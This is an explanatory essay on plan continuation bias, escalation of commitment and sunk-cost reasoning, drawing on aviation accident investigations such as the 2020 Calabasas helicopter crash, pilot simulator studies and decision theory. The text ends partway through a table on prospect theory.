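# Plan continuation bias and escalation of commitment in human operators, and their counterparts in AI agents

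## What it means to continue a failing plan

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to carry on with the original plan when changed conditions call for another one. The term comes from aviation, where the usual example is a crew that continues with a landing after a storm has reached the airport. Pilots call it get-there-itis or press-on-itis. Organisational researchers study a slower form, escalation of commitment, in which people put more resources into a course of action after feedback that it is failing. The choice between continuing and stopping also arises with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools.

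The terms "plan continuation bias" and "escalation of commitment" both imply that continuing was a mistake. Many plans that run into trouble are still worth continuing, so using either term requires a standard for judging when a plan should have been abandoned.

### Minutes in a cockpit, years in a project

Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, who studied 19 airline accidents for NASA, explained the aviation term "plan continuation bias" in *Pressing the Approach* (Flight Safety Foundation, December 2006). They traced the bias to a combination of organisational pressure, the limits of human cognition, and incomplete or ambiguous information. According to NASA slides from 2009, it also works below awareness, so the pilot never steps back to reassess. The term has since entered official use. In *CFIT and Plan Continuation Bias* (2022), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, names the bias as a possible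 major factor in controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

All this can happen within minutes. Berman and Dismukes quote part of the radio log of a Southwest Airlines flight that ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, in 2000. The crew received clearance to land six minutes and twenty seconds after the controller's first turn towards the final approach. A crew in that position also has to fly the aircraft, and Berman and Dismukes argue that overloaded crews tend to react to events as they come and stop asking whether the approach is going to work.

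Escalation of commitment unfolds over a longer period than plan continuation bias. Sleesman, a management researcher who reviewed the field with three colleagues, mentions a hospital in England that kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade. People in that position have time to hold meetings, gather figures and defend themselves, so the explanations for their behavior are different. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, attributed escalation in large part to decision makers' unwillingness to admit that their earlier spending was in vain. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, described a cycle in which people who have suffered a setback commit more because doing so can often recover their losses.

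The two lines of research also gather evidence differently. Accident analysts work backwards from a crash to reconstruct what the crew knew at each moment. Organisational psychologists, following an investment experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976, more often give people a failing project and measure how much they put into it, though they also write case histories. The aviation work is therefore detailed but has few comparison flights that ended well. The experiments have comparison groups, but their participants don't face the danger and time pressure of a crew descending at 2,600 feet a minute.

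A third term, sunk cost, is narrower than the other two. It means money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) define the sunk-cost effect as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after an investment of money, effort or time. They illustrate it with two friends who have tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest and the other paid twelve dollars. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides the game is not worth going out in the snow, but his friend insists on going so as not to waste the twelve dollars, which are gone either way.

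In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) distinguish the sunk-cost effect from escalation, though much of the literature treats them as one thing. A ticket holder has paid in full and only has to decide whether to use the ticket, whereas the manager of a half-built project must pay again before getting anything at all. Following earlier reviewers, they count the sunk-cost effect as one of several drivers of escalation. An approach to a runway looks more like the half-built project, since it doesn't get anyone to their destination until the aircraft lands.

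### The forward-looking rule

Economists have a standard for all these cases. Continue only if the expected value still to come exceeds the cost still to come, and only if the difference beats the best alternative. Write *p* for the chance of success, *V* for what success is worth, *C* for the cost still to come and *A* for the net worth of the best alternative, which is zero if stopping brings nothing and costs nothing. Then continuing makes sense when

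*pV* − *C* > *A*.

The formula does not include past spending. Suppose a firm has spent 80 on a project. Finishing it will cost another 30, and the finished project will be worth 50.

| Still to spend | Chance of success | Expected value still to come | Worth of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 25 | −5 |
| 30 | 70% | 35 | +5 |
| 10 | 50% | 25 | +15 |

The firm has spent 80 and must spend another 30 to finish a project that will be worth 50 if it succeeds. The break-even chance of success is 30/50, or 60%. The firm should continue if the chance is higher and stop if it is lower, whether it has already spent 8, 80 or 800. Including the 80 in the calculation doesn't change the decision. At a 70% chance, the firm loses 80 if it stops and an expected 75 if it continues, so continuing is still better by 5. This is true even though starting the project was a mistake, since the firm will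 have paid 110 for something worth 50 if it succeeds.

Whether to continue should depend as much on the alternatives as on the project's own expected return. If the firm could put the same 30 into something else and clear 8, that would be better than continuing for +5. Stopping can also cost money. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, count four quantities in a decision to recommit: the benefits and costs of completing the project, and the benefits and costs that arise only if it stops. If the firm owes a customer 10 on cancellation, stopping is worth −10, so continuing at a 50% chance, which is worth −5, loses less.

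The rule is hard to follow partly because of how the choice looks to the person making it. At a 50% chance, stopping means a certain loss of 80, while continuing means losing either 60 or 110. Continuing is worse on average, but people who see stopping as a loss (a loss frame) tend to continue. Berman and Dismukes see a similar preference in pilots who accept a very small risk of an accident to avoid the certain expense and delay of a go-around, in which they abandon the approach and climb away to try again or divert.

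### Being nearly finished

In the last row of the table, a project with an even chance of success is well worth continuing with 10 left to spend, though it was not with 30 left. Being near the end can be a good reason to continue. In *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, Northcraft and Wolf (1984) used an accountant's rate of return to model how money already spent changes the expected return on money still to be spent. They wanted to work out when bad news is relevant to the decision to finish.

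Money spent and nearness to completion usually grow together, and people combine them into one argument for continuing. In November 1981, with Congress due to review the funding of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Sasser said that terminating the project "at this late stage" would waste the funds already invested. Arkes and Blumer quote him as an example of sunk-cost reasoning, and his appeal to the funds already invested fits that description. His point about the late stage might have been sound, but to support it he needed to compare the cost of finishing with the value of a finished waterway.

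Biologists faced the same problem. Robert Trivers reasoned in 1972 that a parent short of resources will favour the older of two offspring because it has invested more in it. Dawkins and Carlisle answered four years later that the older one is the better prospect because it needs less from now on. Both explanations predict the same preference, so observing which offspring a parent favours cannot show which is right. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reproduces a summary of an experiment that could. Maestripieri and Alleva put a male intruder in with mother mice on the eighth day of lactation. Some mothers had reared eight pups throughout, some had reared four, and some had reared eight until the experimenters took four away a few hours before the test. Mothers with eight pups at the time of the test defended their litters harder. Mothers with four defended them equally, whether they had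 been feeding four pups or eight. Mice, at least, seem to respond to the number of pups they still have rather than to their past investment.

In people, much of what looks like a sunk-cost effect may be the completion effect, a greater willingness to continue because the goal is near, regardless of how much has been spent. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, found that the completion effect drove investment intentions among bank managers and business students, and they found no typical sunk-cost effects. Their result does not show whether those people were wrong. Being near the goal justifies continuing only if it lowers *C* or raises *p*, and sometimes it does neither. A pilot two miles from the runway needs little more fuel to reach it, but the cost that matters on a bad approach is the risk of the landing, all of which is still to come. The helicopter magazine *Vertical*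 describes the thinking well: the shift has been long, the passengers expect to arrive on time, and the finish line is so close.

### When persistence is right

Bad news is often only weak evidence that a project will fail. Suppose the firm with 30 left to spend starts from a 70% chance of success, and discouraging reports turn up in 60% of projects that go on to succeed and 80% of those that fail. One such report lowers the chance to about 64%, still above the break-even of 60%, so the firm should carry on. A second, independent report lowers it to 57%, and the firm should stop. A manager who quits at every setback would drop this project too early, but an observer who sees a manager continue after the first report can't tell whether that manager would also continue after ten.

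Continuing can also provide information. In the 50% case, finishing was worth −5. Suppose, though, that the first 5 of the remaining 30 pays for a test that will show for certain whether the project works. The firm then spends the other 25 only if the test comes out well, and gets something worth 50. Half the time it gains 25, so the plan is worth 12.5 less 5, or +7.5. The firm should therefore pay for the test, even though committing in advance to finish the project would be a mistake. All of this value depends on the firm stopping if the test comes out badly.

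Leaving may be expensive to reverse, too. A company that closes a plant in a slump must pay to enter the industry again if demand returns, so when prospects are uncertain it can be worth staying open to find out. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, found that uncertainty discouraged firms from leaving an industry only where entering and leaving involved sizeable sunk costs.

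The 80 already spent doesn't enter the calculation once *p* and *C* are settled, but it may help to estimate them. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that reacting to sunk costs is rational in a broad range of situations, because past spending carries information, because reputations are at stake, or because money and time are limited. In an earlier passage quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and colleagues consider a project whose total cost is unknown. Each payment that fails to finish it gives the firm information about how much more it will take. A large past outlay suggests that success is close if the chance of finishing with the next payment rises as spending mounts, but it is a warning if that chance falls. Past spending is uninformative only if the chance is exactly constant. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely describe an investor who has forgotten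 her original forecast but can infer from what she once paid that she must have thought well of the project. None of these arguments treats the money spent as a reason in itself. Wanting the 80 back is different from recognizing that a builder who expected to finish for 50 and has spent 80 should doubt her estimate that finishing will take another 30.

Some philosophers go further and defend honouring the cost itself. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) relays Thomas Kelly's argument that present actions can redeem past ones, so that if others have made great sacrifices for some end, one may reasonably want those sacrifices not to have been in vain. Doody holds that it is reasonable to want one's conduct over time to form a story that others can follow and that doesn't reveal flaws that would put off potential teammates. According to IESE, a business school,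 the psychologists Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie offer a related defence, arguing that people with incomplete preferences can rationally stick with a choice for the sake of consistency.

Most of this fits the rule if redemption or reputation counts towards *V*, though Kelly might well say that this misses his point. Either way, the reasoning is clearly dangerous. Arkes and Blumer recall that during the Vietnam War some people opposed ending the fighting short of total victory because stopping would waste the lives already lost. That is almost exactly Kelly's argument, and anyone who accepts it still has to weigh the lives that further fighting would take.

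### Judging a decision someone else made

The rule is harder to apply to a real decision than to invented numbers, because the observer has to guess what *p*, *V* and *C* looked like at the time. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, point out that aviation often has no clear standard for a correct decision. They add that the outcome is a poor substitute, because one aircraft may land safely in shifting winds and the next may not, even though both crews made the same choice. They are more willing to call a decision an error when a rule prescribes a single response, as when an aircraft is over its take-off weight limit, or when the crew never considered a readily available option.

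Michael Bowen, a management scholar, made a similar complaint about the research on organisations. Definitions of escalation tend to assume that the failure is visible. Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry, *Escalation of Commitment*, for example, refers to "objective evidence" against continuing. Bowen argued that information can show a project is failing only against a criterion set beforehand, and that managers of large projects often have none. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues add that the literature never explained how a situation could be both failing and uncertain. They argue that without a clear failure, continuing is a dilemma rather than an error.

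Their test case is EXPO 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its operations lost more than $300 million. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw treated it as a prototype of escalation. But when Radzicki and colleagues interviewed William Bennett, the provincial premier behind the fair, he listed aims that ticket revenue would not measure: international attention, tourism, trade with Pacific countries, and lasting infrastructure. On that reading, *V* was much larger than the critics allowed, and the operating loss is little evidence that the plan was failing.

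Bowen is right that an accounting loss does not show that continuing was a bad decision. But his argument goes too far if it means that uncertainty rules out error, because the firm in the example above is uncertain throughout and can still make the wrong choice. Bennett's list, as the interviewers report it, includes no amounts. Unless somebody had written down beforehand what trade and international attention were worth, they could have justified a fair at $1.5 billion or at twice that.

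## Visual flights continued into cloud

A pilot flying by sight has a stopping criterion written in advance, which Bowen found missing in many large projects. Visual flight rules (VFR) set a minimum visibility and a minimum distance from cloud. Around an airport such as Burbank, the basic minimum visibility is three miles. Elsewhere, according to the FAA's *Silver Linings, Silver Bullets, and Other Fictions*, it can be as low as one mile, with the aircraft clear of cloud. Weather below the minimums counts as instrument meteorological conditions (IMC), in which the pilot has to fly by instruments, but pilots on visual flights still continue into it.

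### Why cloud kills

A pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon, and the inner ear is a poor substitute because it cannot distinguish tilt from acceleration. After about 30 seconds in a steady turn, it stops sensing the turn, so the pilot feels level while the aircraft is still banked. If the aircraft then drops and speeds up, the acceleration can feel like a climb. Pilots need training and practice to keep scanning the instruments and to trust them over their senses. *An insidious trap*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), cites a study in which pilots on visual flights lost control 178 seconds after entering simulated IMC.

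Pilots who keep control can still hit ground they cannot see. *Inadvertent VFR-into-IMC Flights*, by Gallo, Alhallaf and colleagues, reviews work by Ison that compared 40 fatal accidents on visual flights into instrument meteorological conditions (IMC) with 40 other fatal accidents. The visual flights into IMC were ten times more likely to involve mountainous or elevated terrain.

These accidents are uncommon but usually fatal. In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, Wiegmann and Goh (2000) examined more than 14,000 US general aviation accidents (mostly private flying) from 1990 to 1997. Visual flights into IMC made up 2.5% of the accidents and about 11% of the deaths. Three-quarters of these accidents were fatal, compared with 18% of the others. For the decade to 1985, Gallo and colleagues cite figures showing that such flights made up 4% of accidents and 19% of deaths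 in the United States, and 6% and 26% in Canada.

More recent figures show no improvement in survival. AOPA now puts the fatality rate at 86%. By comparison, about 17% of all US general aviation accidents in 2023 were fatal (186 of 1,097), according to AOPA's *McSpadden Report*. *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents* (Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 367 fatal accidents from 2003 to 2021 in which the pilot had lost track of the aircraft's attitude or motion. It found fewer such accidents than earlier analyses had, but the fatality rate was still 94%. The accidents were strongly linked to pilots with under 500 hours, and those in IMC were likely to involve pilots who had meant to fly by sight.

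All these rates are based only on accidents and leave out pilots who entered cloud and came out safely, so they don't measure the chance of dying on any one entry.

### Calabasas, 26 January 2020

In *Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed one such flight almost second by second. A Sikorsky S-76B helicopter left Santa Ana, south of Los Angeles, at 9:07 with eight passengers, bound for Camarillo. The pilot had an instrument rating and 8,577 flying hours, but only about 75 of those hours were instrument flying, nearly all of it simulated. His company was authorized for visual flights only.

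The day before, the pilot had flown the same client to the same airport almost directly, crossing the Santa Monica mountains at about 2,000 feet. On the 26th, an unusually deep layer of moist sea air covered the region, with cloud up to about 2,400 feet. He told the charter broker that he would go "up and around" the weather, north past Burbank, around Van Nuys and then west along US 101.

| Time | Weather cue | Alternatives |
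|---|---|---|
| 6:57 | Forecasts of low cloud and mist; he ticks "ceiling less than 2,000 ft" on the company's risk form | Delay or cancel, as the company did 150 times for weather in 2019 |
| 8:51 | Van Nuys reports 2.5 miles, worse than the forecast | Fill in a new form, which would require a call to the director of operations and an alternative plan |
| 9:20 to 9:32 | Burbank has 2.5 miles and a ceiling of 1,100 ft; he circles while other traffic passes | Return to Santa Ana, which had 4 miles at take-off |
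| 9:32 to 9:39 | The controller reports nearly identical weather at Van Nuys | Ask to land at Burbank or Van Nuys |
| 9:42 | Low, uneven cloud over rising ground along US 101 | Slow down from 140 knots, turn back, or land |
| 9:44:34 | Already entering cloud | Set up a steady climb at 75 to 80 knots, hold the heading, use the autopilot, declare an emergency |

He crossed the Burbank and Van Nuys airspace on a special clearance, which allows visual flight in less than the basic minimum visibility. At 9:44:34 he told a controller that he was climbing above the cloud. His instructor had taught pilots in Los Angeles to do that if they ended up in cloud, but to fly slower than he was flying and to talk to anyone only after they had the aircraft under control. The helicopter climbed at 1,500 feet a minute in a gradual left turn, which tightened after 36 seconds. It reached 2,370 feet, just short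 of the reported cloud tops, and began to fall. Two seconds later the pilot told the controller he was climbing to 4,000 feet. The last position signal came 62 seconds after the climb began, and everyone on board died.

Investigators found no sign that the company, the broker or the client had pressed the pilot to fly. The company had cancelled on this client because of weather before, and its director of operations had told pilots to land, call the passengers a taxi and get a hotel room if they had to. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had probably put pressure on himself. He was the client's friend and preferred pilot, trusted to fly the client's children, and likely did not want to disappoint him.

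Having no alternative plan also put the pilot at a disadvantage. The flight would still have scored as low-risk on a new risk form, and the director, who had checked the weather himself, would probably not have cancelled it. But the form would have required the pilot to decide before takeoff where else he could go, and the NTSB thought this might have helped him divert.

The evidence for plan continuation bias is weaker. The NTSB wrote in its analysis that the pilot "may have experienced" it, and in its findings that the bias "likely" influenced his decision. In the statement of probable cause, the agency listed the bias as a contributing factor and applied "likely" only to the self-induced pressure. The investigators inferred the bias because continuing was out of character for him and he was about 25 miles from an airport with acceptable weather. They had no recording of what he said to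 himself or his passengers, because the company had removed the cockpit voice recorder, as the rules allowed. Good weather at Camarillo was also a sensible reason to continue, provided he could get there without entering cloud.

### Thirty-two pilots in a simulator

Wiegmann and Goh recruited 32 pilots without instrument ratings from the University of Illinois training programme to compare those who continued with those who turned back in the same weather. The pilots were given a map, a flight plan and a forecast, and flew a solo cross-country of about 85 nautical miles on a desktop simulator, lasting about an hour. For roughly 45 minutes, visibility was 5 miles under an overcast at 5,000 feet. Conditions then fell below the visual minimums, to 2 miles and 1,500 feet. The pilots had five minutes to flip a switch if they wanted to divert, after which the screen went blank and they filled in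 a questionnaire.

Twenty-two continued and ten diverted.

| Measure | Continued | Diverted | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in visibility estimate | 1.4 miles too high | 0 | Yes |
| Average error in ceiling estimate | 2,270 ft too high | 2,213 ft too high | No |
| Own skill and judgment, from 1 to 7 | 4.64 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Willingness to take risks, from 1 to 7 | 3.85 | 3.35 | No |
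| Frequency of taking risks, from 1 to 7 | 2.94 | 3.50 | No |
| Chance that an accident is due to weather | 34% | 50% | Yes |

The visibility error matters most because many of the pilots who continued may have believed they were still within the rules. Visibility was 2 miles, but they estimated it at about 3.4 on average, above the three-mile minimum. They also thought they were less vulnerable than other people. They put the chance that pilot error would be the cause of an accident at 39% for accidents in general, but at 21% for one of their own. The pilots who diverted gave nearly the same figure for both. The groups did not differ in flying hours, age or certificates, or in the importance they gave to passengers' opinions or getting home, but the flights had no passengers and no pilot was actually trying to get home.

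Wiegmann and Goh sorted 87.1% of the pilots into the right group by combining the visibility estimate with self-rated skill and self-rated frequency of risk-taking. This is less impressive than it sounds because guessing "continue" for everybody would have been right 69% of the time. They had also chosen the candidate measures because those already differed between the same two groups, and they don't report testing the method on new pilots.

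A more serious problem with the visibility result is that the pilots gave their estimates after they had decided. Someone who has just flown on for five minutes has a reason to remember the view as better than it was, so the decision could have produced the estimate. Asking for estimates during the flight would help settle this, though the question might alert the pilot.

### Weather that gets worse slowly

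Pilots judge visibility by eye, and Wiegmann and Goh suggest that they have trouble distinguishing good weather, marginal weather and IMC when the change is gradual. Suppose visibility falls from 5 miles to 2 in quarter-mile steps. A pilot who compares each view with the one before sees twelve drops of between 5% and 11%, none of them alarming. Comparing the last view with the first would reveal a 60% loss, but the pilot would have to remember how the first view looked, despite having been busy flying since.

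A pilot's estimates of visibility and ceiling can also affect each other, since both are judged through the same air. Haze blurs the cloud base, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate, and a ceiling that seems safely high can make poor visibility seem less threatening. How much this happens is uncertain. The pilots who diverted in the simulator judged visibility correctly on average but overestimated the ceiling by more than 2,000 feet, so an error in one estimate doesn't always carry over to the other. The experiment also didn't vary how fast the weather changed, which Wiegmann and Goh list as a subject for further study.

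Reported ceilings varied little along the route of the helicopter that crashed at Calabasas, from 1,000 feet above the ground at Santa Ana to 1,100 feet at both Burbank and Van Nuys. But those heights are measured from the ground at each airport. Van Nuys is 802 feet above sea level, so the cloud base there was about 1,900 feet above sea level. Near the crash site it was 1,300 to 1,400 feet, possibly lower in places. The helicopter had flown at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 feet since passing Burbank, and it entered cloud at 1,370 feet. The pilot could have lost sight of the ground while holding the same altitude that had kept the helicopter clear of cloud for the previous ten minutes.

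The final loss of visibility may have been sudden. A local pilot told the investigators that in such weather a westbound flight above US 101 would meet dense fog rather suddenly, just where the road drops down the hill. Speed made this worse. The NTSB estimated visibility under the cloud near the site at 1 to 1.5 miles. A helicopter covers that distance in 22 to 34 seconds at 140 knots, and in 52 to 78 seconds at 60 knots, the low end of the range another of the company's pilots gave for poor visibility. Slowing to 60 knots would have given the pilot more than twice as long to see the fog and turn, even if he had recognised it no earlier.

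### Misread weather or accepted risk

A pilot who continues may not know how bad the weather is, or may know and go on anyway. The simulator results and some of the accident files support the explanation that pilots misread the weather. Gallo and colleagues report that investigators classed 92 of 409 US accidents between 1990 and 1997 (22.5%) as inadvertent, meaning that the pilot had not intended to enter IMC. Most of the accidents were not classed this way, although investigators had to judge the intentions of pilots who had usually died.

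In a later simulator study by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, however, about a third of the 36 pilots estimated visibility and ceiling accurately, and the rest were split fairly evenly between overestimating and underestimating. If that holds generally, pilots are often wrong about the weather but have no strong tendency to see it as better than it is. Such errors would lead some pilots to turn back too early and others to continue.

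Survivors give mixed accounts. Gallo and colleagues interviewed eleven pilots who had flown into IMC inadvertently. The pilots had received briefings but were surprised to meet IMC. Because the researchers had selected pilots who entered by accident, this surprise is weak evidence of how often pilots enter IMC that way. Knecht and Lenz surveyed 100 pilots who had reported weather incidents to NASA. Of the 55 who held an instrument rating but not an airline transport certificate, 30 flew directly into cloud or fog. Shappell and colleagues interviewed 25 pilots who had run into bad weather, and most said they had been aware of it on the way. The researchers thought these pilots had underestimated the danger.

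Misreading the weather is unlikely to explain some of these accidents. In January 2023 a private pilot without an instrument rating wanted to fly home at night from an airport in the south-eastern United States because he had an international flight to catch the next day. He asked the airport staff about the weather along his route. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, they advised him not to go and booked him a hotel. He took off anyway, flew into IMC and died in a crash near Dawsonville, Georgia.

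The Calabasas pilot seems to have done some of both. He knew visibility around Burbank was below the basic minimum, since he had asked for special clearance to cross the area. He may also have misjudged the fog ahead; investigators could not establish what he saw in the last minute before he entered the cloud. Once inside, he did not declare an emergency. The NTSB suggested that he may not have wanted to admit breaking the visual rules and did not expect to be in cloud for long. The reported cloud tops were about 1,000 feet above him and he was climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, so he could have expected to be out in about 40 seconds.

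The two explanations call for different remedies. If pilots misread the weather, a written minimum of three miles does little good, because a pilot who sees three and a half miles where there are two will think he is obeying it. He needs practice judging the weather by eye. Between 2007 and 2018 the NTSB repeatedly asked the FAA to require training in weather cues for certain commercial operations, and after Calabasas it asked for simulators that show pilots deteriorating weather, which instructors cannot safely recreate in a real helicopter. It claimed only that such training "has the potential" to improve decisions, and it cited no trial in which trained pilots turned back sooner. That is weak support for a requirement, though a simulator session costs far less than a crash. Such training would have done little for the pilot at Dawsonville, who had asked about the weather and received good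 advice.

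## Whether distance flown and fear of loss make pilots continue

The crash at Dawsonville shows that misreading the weather can't be the only reason pilots press on. One popular alternative explanation is that the farther pilots have flown, the more they want to reach their destination. Another is that they see turning back as a certain loss and gamble to avoid it. Some evidence supports each idea, but the experiments conflict.

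### Where on the route the accidents happen

O'Hare and Owen, in *Cross-Country VFR Accidents*, worked out how far into its planned flight each of 77 aircraft was when it crashed in New Zealand between 1988 and 2000.

| Type of crash | Number | Average share of planned distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| All weather crashes | 28 | 77.9% |
| – visual flight into IMC | 12 | 71.3% |
| – precautionary landing | 9 | 70.4% |
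| – turbulence, downdraughts and other weather | 7 | 95.8% |
| Loss of control or collision | 14 | 46.8% |
| Sudden failure, mostly of the engine | 31 | 59.5% |

O'Hare and Owen compared crashes under the pilot's control with crashes after sudden failures, such as an engine quitting, which happen regardless of the pilot's state of mind. They reasoned that if pilots grow bolder as a flight goes on, the crashes under the pilot's control should come later. They found no such difference, with averages of 73 and 78 nautical miles from departure. A difference appeared only when they separated the weather crashes, which came late in the flight, from the other crashes under the pilot's control. They had not set out to make that comparison.

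The pilots who made precautionary landings, giving up on the destination to put the aircraft down before the weather got worse, crashed at almost the same point in the flight as those who flew into IMC. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pilots were pressing on. Perhaps pilots tend to meet bad weather late, because they can see the weather at the departure airport and stay on the ground if it is poor, while the forecast for the rest of the route gets older as they fly. O'Hare and Owen had no record of where each pilot first met bad weather, so they could not rule this out.

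Batt and O'Hare (2005), in *General aviation pilot behaviours in the face of adverse weather*, examined 491 Australian accident and incident reports, a larger sample that includes pilots who met bad weather and avoided it. Where the event could be placed on the route, 66% of the 123 flights into IMC had passed the halfway point, compared with 45% of the 49 flights on which the pilot took action to avoid the weather. There were therefore about 1.6 flights into IMC for every avoidance in the first half of the route, and 3.7 in the second. If pilots were simply meeting bad weather late, flights into IMC and avoidances should have risen together. But the ratio depends on who files a report, and a pilot who turns back early without trouble may have nothing to report.

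Batt and O'Hare also tried to separate the effect of distance flown from that of distance remaining. After adjusting for the number of flights of each length, they found that the frequency of weather events varied with distance to the destination but not significantly with distance from departure. This fits the completion effect, which Garland and Conlon found in investment decisions, better than it fits sunk cost, but it is weak evidence for either because the figures pool all three kinds of response to weather. Trouble near the destination also has a practical explanation, since a pilot who has been flying above a layer of cloud has to descend there.

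### Bad weather early or late

Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, had pilots encounter instrument meteorological conditions (IMC) either early or late in a simulated cross-country flight, and recorded how long and how far they flew into the weather before diverting. The early group flew longer into the weather and gave more optimistic estimates of it than the late group. This is the opposite of what would be expected if time and effort already spent made pilots continue. Pilots with more flight experience turned back sooner.

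A pilot who meets bad weather late in a flight has flown further and has less far to go, so sunk cost and the completion effect both predict that the pilot will continue. The pilot has also seen good weather for longer, which may have the opposite effect. According to *The Influence of Motivation and Investment on the Length of Time* (Saxton, 2008), Wiegmann and colleagues suggested that pilots who meet cloud soon after take-off still trust the forecast and fly on while they try to resolve the contradiction, whereas pilots further along assume that the forecast is out of date. A long stretch of steady weather also makes a change easier to notice.

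*Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions* (Walmsley, 2016) offers some support for this. In written scenarios, 201 pilots tended to rely too heavily on the first weather information they received. This tendency can explain the 2002 result only if the forecast's influence also weakens as the flight goes on. Even then, the result shows only that expectations outweighed any pull from the destination, so a weaker sunk-cost effect could have been present too.

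Saxton's own experiment, a master's thesis, independently varied the time pilots had invested and the money at stake. Forty instrument-rated pilots flew a simulated 42-minute visual flight from Daytona Beach to Gainesville, supposedly carrying a liver for a patient. The weather began to worsen after 12 minutes for half of them and after 30 minutes for the rest. Every pilot received $25, and half were promised another $20 if they reached Gainesville. Saxton staged a radio failure so that nobody could ask to switch to instrument rules, then timed how long each pilot flew on, up to a maximum of 15 minutes.

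| | Weather worsened early | Weather worsened late |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for arriving | 12.8 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| No bonus | 7.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

The pilots with both a bonus and a long flight behind them turned back soonest, although Saxton had expected them to continue longest. Neither the timing of the weather nor the bonus had a significant effect overall, but their interaction did. The bonus kept pilots going about five minutes longer when the weather turned early, and made no significant difference when it turned late. Without the bonus, the early group turned back slightly sooner than the late group, so Saxton's discussion goes too far in treating the experiment as confirmation that early weather makes pilots fly on for longer.

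It is also unclear whether continuing was a mistake. The simulator settings never took visibility below three miles, the basic minimum for visual flight, and Saxton concedes that the weather on the screen looked better than the settings. All forty pilots landed safely. The experiment shows that a small payment can affect how long student-age pilots persist in doubtful weather, but it provides much less evidence about flying into cloud.

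Two decades after his study with Wiegmann and Goh, O'Hare (2024) returned to the question in *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight*. Thirty-six licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights. One followed a coast in worsening weather, in which pilots were tempted into scud running (flying low under the cloud to keep the ground in sight). The other crossed a mountain range while cloud spread out beneath the aircraft. Pilots broke the visual flight rules on 42% of the flights. In the coastal scenario, those who had flown further were more likely to continue. O'Hare reports no such effect for the mountain crossing.

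Pilots who continued also saw the risks differently and tolerated more risk, but they gave these answers after making their decision, as pilots did with the visibility estimates in Wiegmann and Goh's simulator. Those who continued tended to be more active and better qualified than the others, whereas in the 2002 study the more experienced pilots turned back sooner.

The 2002 study measured how long pilots flew into bad weather before diverting, whereas the 2024 study recorded whether they continued. The weather may matter too. Pilots under a lowering coastal cloud can watch it descend, so perhaps an outdated forecast is less likely to mislead them and the wish to arrive influences them more. This explanation is a guess, and the effect appeared in one of two scenarios with 36 pilots, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

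Routes of different lengths would settle more than another comparison of early and late weather on one route. Suppose three groups of pilots meet the same weather at these points:

| Group | Miles flown | Miles left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 30 |

On a single 120-mile route, only groups A and C are possible, because each extra mile flown leaves one mile less to fly. Adding B lets the experimenter compare it with C, which differs only in the distance left. A and B have the same distance left, but B has flown further and has also seen good weather for longer. Giving half of each group a fresh forecast just before the weather turns would show how much the age of the forecast matters.

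It is reasonable to suspect that pilots become more willing to continue the farther they have flown, but until someone does this, the evidence is limited to accident records from two countries and one simulation set on a coast. There is even less evidence that the cause is money or effort already spent rather than being close to the destination.

### Turning back as a certain loss

In 1995, O'Hare and Smitheram tested whether framing a choice in terms of losses or gains affects pilots' decisions to continue a hypothetical flight into deteriorating weather. According to Wiegmann and Goh, pilots were less likely to continue when the experimenters' wording led them to see flying on in terms of losses and diverting in terms of gains. The effect did not appear when pilots framed the choice themselves.

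Nobody words the choice for a pilot in a real cockpit, so the result with the pilots' own frames is more direct evidence on whether pilots continue because they see a diversion as a loss. It doesn't support that claim. The result with imposed frames doesn't show it either, but it suggests that an instructor could make diverting more attractive by describing it as safety gained, and O'Hare and Owen recommend teaching along those lines.

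Prospect theory also supports the claim less than it appears to. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory to describe how people choose between risky options. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is where the idea of a loss frame comes from. But it also holds that people overweight small probabilities, which should make them cautious about rare disasters.

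A version of the theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 shows which tendency wins. A loss of size *x* with probability *p* feels as bad, up to a constant that cancels out here, as *w*(*p*) × *x*^0.88, where

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

Suppose diverting now means a loss of 1, while flying on for a look gives the pilot an even chance of getting through with no loss and an even chance of having to turn back later with a loss of 2. The average loss is 1 either way. But the formula gives the 50% chance of the larger loss a weight of only 0.45, and by its calculation flying on feels like a loss of 0.84, compared with 1 for diverting, so the pilot flies on.

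Now suppose that the danger in flying on is a crash, and that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as diverting.

| Chance of a crash, as the pilot sees it | Average loss from continuing | Weight given to that chance | Felt loss from continuing | Choice, if diverting costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
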